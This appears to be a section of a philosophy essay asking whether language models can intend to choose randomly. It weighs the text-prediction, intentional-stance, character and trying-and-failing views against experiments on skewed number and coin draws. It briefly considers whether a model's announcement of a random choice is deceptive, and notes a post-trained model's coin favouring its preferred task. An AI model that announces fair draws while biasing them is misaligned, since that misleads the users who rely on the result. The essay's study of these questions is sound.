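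It may seem odd that anyone could intend a random answer, since nobody who flips a coin intends heads. Speaks's (2004) lecture notes, *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, describe another of Bratman's examples. A person plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked, so that hitting both targets would shut them down and lose both games. The player intentionally hits the first target. Bratman argues that the player did not intend to hit that target in particular, because the player had the same attitude to both targets and it would be irrational to intend to hit both.

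Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally while carrying out a different intention. A speaker who intends to give a random number can therefore give 58 intentionally without having intended to say 58. Speaks points out a weakness in this argument: trying to hit a target may already involve intending to hit it. Even so, it seems clear enough that a person can intend to follow a coin flip without intending either result.

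Intending may also require certain beliefs. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the party tomorrow night" and then add "I may not go". Some philosophers go further and say that an intention is a belief that one will do something, reached by reasoning about what to do. Bratman thinks this is too strict. He describes an absent-minded person who intends to stop at a shop on the way home but, knowing their own habits, doesn't believe they will. Bratman asks only that a rational person's intentions fit together into a plan consistent with their beliefs.

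On both accounts, a speaker who doesn't know about their bias can still intend to choose randomly. They believe they will choose evenly, as the strict account requires, and their plan doesn't conflict with their beliefs, as Bratman's requires. They have the intention but fail to carry it out, like someone who rolls a loaded die believing it to be fair. Knowing about the bias is a bigger obstacle, because someone who knows that a die always lands on six can't rationally plan to get a fair result from it, although they could still intend to find another die.

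These conditions assume that the speaker has beliefs and plans. The four views below differ on whether it does, or on which speaker has them.

### Predicted text without an intention

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which produce text that resembles meaningful speech without any intention to communicate. The best argument for this view is that it explains the announcement and the number separately. People often write phrases like "I'll choose randomly" when asked for a number, so a system trained on their text will produce them too, followed by a number that fits. The phrase need not have any connection to how the system produces the number.

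The hidden-number tests support this explanation. Models went along with the claim that they had a number in mind even though nothing in the conversation fixed one, which suggests that a statement about a choice can simply suit that point in a game.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue for a stronger conclusion in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, namely that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They reject the replies that a model could borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers and that relations among concepts are enough for meaning. If they are right, "I'll choose randomly" is neither true nor false when a model produces it, so it can't be a lie.

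The conclusion has less practical effect than it might seem to, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output. People can presumably gain false beliefs from it too. A raffle organizer who relied on the announcement would be misled whether or not it had a literal meaning.

Models also adjust their draws to the request. GPT-4o changed its answer when Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, and it avoided options that the prompt ruled out. Some models call a random-number generator when they have access to one. A defender of the text-only view can reply that human writing contains many examples of people following instructions, so predicting it well includes predicting what those people would do.

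That reply is reasonable, but it could be given for almost any behaviour. If a system kept track of a goal and found ways around every obstacle, someone could still say it was predicting what a determined person would do. Behavioural evidence can't refute the view in that form, so its defenders have to explain what an intention involves besides behaviour, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to do for meaning.

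The description "it only predicts text" also fits base models better than assistants. Post-training can reward answers for being good instead of likely, so an assistant's token distribution is no longer just an estimate of what a person would write next. In the coin test that assigned tasks, the coin was roughly fair with the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the post-trained version favoured the side that led to the preferred task. This difference came from post-training, which the description leaves out, but it doesn't show that the model had an intention.

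### Intention as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a reliable way to predict what it does. A chess player can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. On this view, there is no further question about whether the program really wants to win.

Chalmers offers a more cautious version for language models, describing them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A quasi-belief helps explain and predict behaviour as a belief would, but the term leaves open whether the system has a real one. The same approach can apply to intentions, so that a model quasi-intends to choose at random if "it intends to choose at random" predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

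On this view, unlike the text-only view, the answer depends on the counts. GPT-4o answered A 200 times in a row, which a system drawing correctly from a 70/30 split would do with a probability of about 10⁻³¹. A system that aimed to give the more likely option would always answer A, and would switch to B when the percentages were swapped, as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o therefore behaved as if its goal was to give the more likely option rather than to choose randomly.

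The conclusion is different for GPT-5.4 on the same request. A correct sampler would miss the target by at least as much as GPT-5.4 did about one time in 30, so "it aims to mix 70/30" is a fair description of GPT-5.4's behaviour. Its 46 answers of B rule out "it always gives the likelier option". But on the three-way split, GPT-5.4 gave one answer nearly every time, and the likelier-option description again fits better. Models can therefore differ in whether they have a quasi-intention to randomize on the same request, and one model can have it on one request and lack it on another.

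People can also intend to mix their choices in one game and not in another, so this result isn't necessarily strange. But a slightly different request to GPT-5.4 needs a different description, and nobody can say in advance which one will fit. This makes the pattern less useful for prediction, which was the reason for attributing an intention.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* gives another reason to see goals in a model's behaviour. In 2022, janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, changed parts of its answer, and let it continue. After most changes, the model adapted to the altered words and then returned to nearly the same ending, that each individual must decide. janus remarked that collapsed output looked more like the work of a goal-directed agent than of a simulator, but did not claim to know what this meant.

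Returning to the same result after a disturbance is a common but unreliable sign of a goal, because a marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom. A better sign is finding a new route when the old one is blocked, and models' favourite numbers don't show this. When Jang and colleagues banned 42, GPT-4o gave other numbers and never returned to 42. A model that was trying to say 42 might have looked for a way around the ban, so 42 seems to be a default rather than a goal.

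Critics object that attributing mental states this way is too easy. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that this approach attributes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. Chalmers accepts part of the point. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post about his paper, quotes him as calling quasi-beliefs "cheap" enough that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can have them. The post replies that someone will eventually have to decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief.

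We can predict a model's draws without deciding whether it can intend to choose randomly. The question matters more if someone wants to blame a speaker for breaking a promise, since we don't blame things that can't intend anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest a stricter standard that considers a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Researchers have plenty of evidence about how models behave when asked for random draws, but almost none about whether a model represents the request as a goal while it produces the answer.

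### A character who intends

The "I" in the sentence may instead refer to a character. Shanahan and colleagues describe chat assistants as playing a role, and the Anthropic researchers who ran the coin test compare the network to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. A novelist can write about an honest woman who rolls a fair die and gets a six. In the story, she intended a fair roll and got one, even though the novelist chose the six because the plot needed it.

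On this view, the assistant in a chat could intend to choose at random while the network that generates its lines produces 42 for other reasons. Accusing the assistant of lying would then be a mistake, like accusing the woman in the novel of loading the die.

The Anthropic researchers also discuss a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The character's author may have intended the mistake, or may not have known better. Similar explanations are possible when a model says it will choose randomly but picks 42 too often. The network may be giving the assistant the human habit of favouring certain numbers, or it may be simulating a character who chooses fairly without being able to produce fair choices.

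The same ambiguity arose in janus's prompts about a fair die, where text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number although the speaker only reported the roll. janus commented that the model was simulating either a weighted die or a dishonest reporter. A weighted die would be a failure of the author, while dishonesty would be a trait of the character, and the probabilities alone don't show which it was.

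The idea of a character also suggests an explanation for collapse. janus observes that each continuation of a prompt by a base model can imply a different past and present, which could include a different speaker. The base model's wider spread of answers could then come from many speakers, each with one favourite number. Post-training makes the same assistant appear in nearly every call, so the same favourite number would keep appearing too.

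Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The die prompts left no room for the speaker's taste, but the answers were still uneven. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o play 100 different survey respondents, the pooled answers were still far too concentrated. That survey asked for opinions, so a more direct test would have a model play many different characters and ask each for a random number.

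Some philosophers doubt that there is any character to have an intention. Jonathan Birch argues that several copies of a model may process one conversation, so the user only imagines a lasting entity with a mind behind the character. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They use Dennett's idea of "real patterns" to argue that a character's mental states could be patterns in the conversation, even if no single machine contains them.

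Birch's objection is less pressing for a random pick than for a long friendship with a chatbot, because the intention has to last only from the announcement to the number, often a few words later in the same reply. The announcement is part of the network's input when it produces the number, whichever machine runs the network.

A more practical problem is that the user is not in the story. The woman's die only has to be fair in the novel, but the raffle has real ticket holders. If the assistant is a character, its words still have effects outside the fiction, and a draw that is random only in the fiction doesn't keep the assistant's promise to the user. The character view can explain why the announcement might be sincere, but it doesn't make the announcement true on the equal-odds reading.

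### Trying and failing, as people do

On the remaining view, the speaker does intend to choose at random but fails, as people do. People also favour 7 when picking a number and switch too often between heads and tails when inventing coin flips, but we don't conclude that they never meant to be random. Bratman's absent-minded shopper shows that an unreliable person can still have intentions, so a model's poor record doesn't rule out intention either.

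The best evidence for this view comes from cases where models had a usable source of randomness. When the prompt included a random number, draws from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B passed the tests they had failed without one. Claude Haiku 5.5 called a random-number generator in nearly every round of Foster's game in November 2026. On Bratman's account, we would expect a speaker who has an aim but no reliable way to achieve it to use a means when one becomes available.

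Other cases look more like not trying than like trying and failing. In Foster's game, Gemma 4 31B worked out that it should mix its moves, then argued for a single one. Without a generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave the more likely of two letters. A person who tried to choose at random and failed would normally give the other letter now and then.

Telling someone who is trying to choose randomly how skewed their choices have been should also help them. A person who learns that they always say 7 can at least say something else next time. But when Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o how skewed its earlier draws had been, its draws barely improved.

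But replacing one number is much easier than choosing between answers with set odds. GPT-4o could also avoid a number when the prompt banned it. To follow the 70/30 instruction in a single answer, a speaker has to make A likely but not certain, and most people have no obvious way to do that in their heads. A person with no coin and no memory of earlier answers might also say A every time, so GPT-4o's failure may be more like a human one than it looks.

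Kirchhof and colleagues found that models are also poor at predicting the distribution of their own answers, so a model that announces a random choice probably doesn't know how likely it is to say 42. As with the loaded die, that ignorance explains how a model could intend to choose randomly and fail, and it makes deliberate deception less plausible. It also prevents the model from noticing the problem in time to look for a better method.

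Some of the announcements may involve pretence. Speaks discusses a karate student who aims a punch at a partner who is certain to dodge. The student may briefly pretend that the fight is real and, within that pretence, intend to land the punch. The Gemini models that described an imaginary die may also have been pretending. If so, their statements express an intention within the pretence, and the comparison with human failure starts to resemble the character view.

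### Whether the sampler belongs to the speaker

None of this settles whether the speaker includes the sampler. If the speaker is only the network, it never makes the final pick. It resembles someone who fills a drum with 100 tickets, 78 of them marked 42, and lets a clerk draw one. If the speaker includes the sampler, the pick belongs to the speaker, much as chance events in a person's nerves are part of that person's choice.

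*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* lists the candidates Chalmers considers for the thing users talk to: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy of the model spread over several machines, and the thread of a conversation. Chalmers favours the thread. If the thread is the speaker, the sampler's picks are part of the speaker's history, because the sampler picked every word the assistant has written in the conversation.

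The chance reading isn't always true just because the speaker always contains a chance process, since containing such a process is different from intending to use it. A person's hand may tremble by chance, but the trembling becomes a method of choosing only when the person decides to rely on it. When a model calls a random-number generator, the call appears in the text as a step towards the draw. The sampler, by contrast, runs at every token, whether or not anyone asked for something random, and the network can't switch it on for a particular choice.

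The network could still use the sampler by assigning A and B logits that produce a 70/30 split. Models that reason about an imaginary die and then write down a number show no sign of doing this. They work out the number in their reasoning, which leaves little probability on any other number when they write it down.

GPT-4o's draws fail the equal-odds reading of "randomly" because the network's probabilities are uneven. Those probabilities are the same whether or not the sampler counts as part of the speaker, so where we draw that boundary affects who made the pick but not why the draws fail.

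### Observations that would separate the views

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes over models' abilities to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Counting more answers of 42 won't settle those disagreements, but some experiments would make one view more attractive than another, because the views lead to different expectations about what saying "I'll choose randomly" does.

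The simplest experiment would test whether the announcement affects the draw. A researcher could start a model's reply with "I'll choose randomly", with "I'll give my favourite", or with neither, and compare the probabilities of the numbers that follow. If they hardly changed, the announcement would look like a stock phrase, consistent with the text-only view. If the first opening spread the answers more evenly, the announcement would be acting partly as a plan. janus found that both davinci and text-davinci-002 spread their answers more evenly when the prompt specified that the number should be random, so the word had some effect on those old models. But there the word was in the prompt's description of the number, and this test would put it in the model's own announcement.

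Giving a model a broken random-number generator, such as one that returns 42 on every call, would test whether the model persists in trying to choose randomly. A model that follows the steps of a random choice without intending equal odds would report 42, while one that intends equal odds should notice the repetition, say that something is wrong, or look for another source. If models did this across many kinds of fault, their behavior would be hard to describe without mentioning a goal, and the view that they intend to be random but sometimes fail would gain the most support.

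Researchers could also tell a model how often it gives each number and offer it no tool. Bratman's consistency condition suggests that a rational speaker with that information would stop promising equal odds or try a different method, such as writing out a long string and calculating from it. If a model repeated the figures correctly and still promised an even choice, its promise would contradict the figures it had stated, which would weaken the comparison with an honest person who doesn't know about a bias.

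Researchers could test the character view by having a model write random numbers for different speakers, including the user. The favourite number would come from the character if only the assistant's numbers clustered on it, and from the network if every speaker gave 42. The test may not work on every assistant, since Gemma 4 31B often repeats one word endlessly or starts writing as the assistant when continuing a user's message.

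The most direct evidence would come from inside the network. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Chalmers has argued for research that identifies an AI system's attitudes, including its beliefs, goals and intentions, from its internal workings. For random choice, researchers would look for activations that appear when a model is asked to randomize, and then change them. The activations would play the role Bratman gives to intentions if weakening them made the model stop looking for a random-number generator and give its usual answer instead, even though it could still state the requested percentages. If weakening them only removed the words "I'll choose randomly", they would represent just the phrase.
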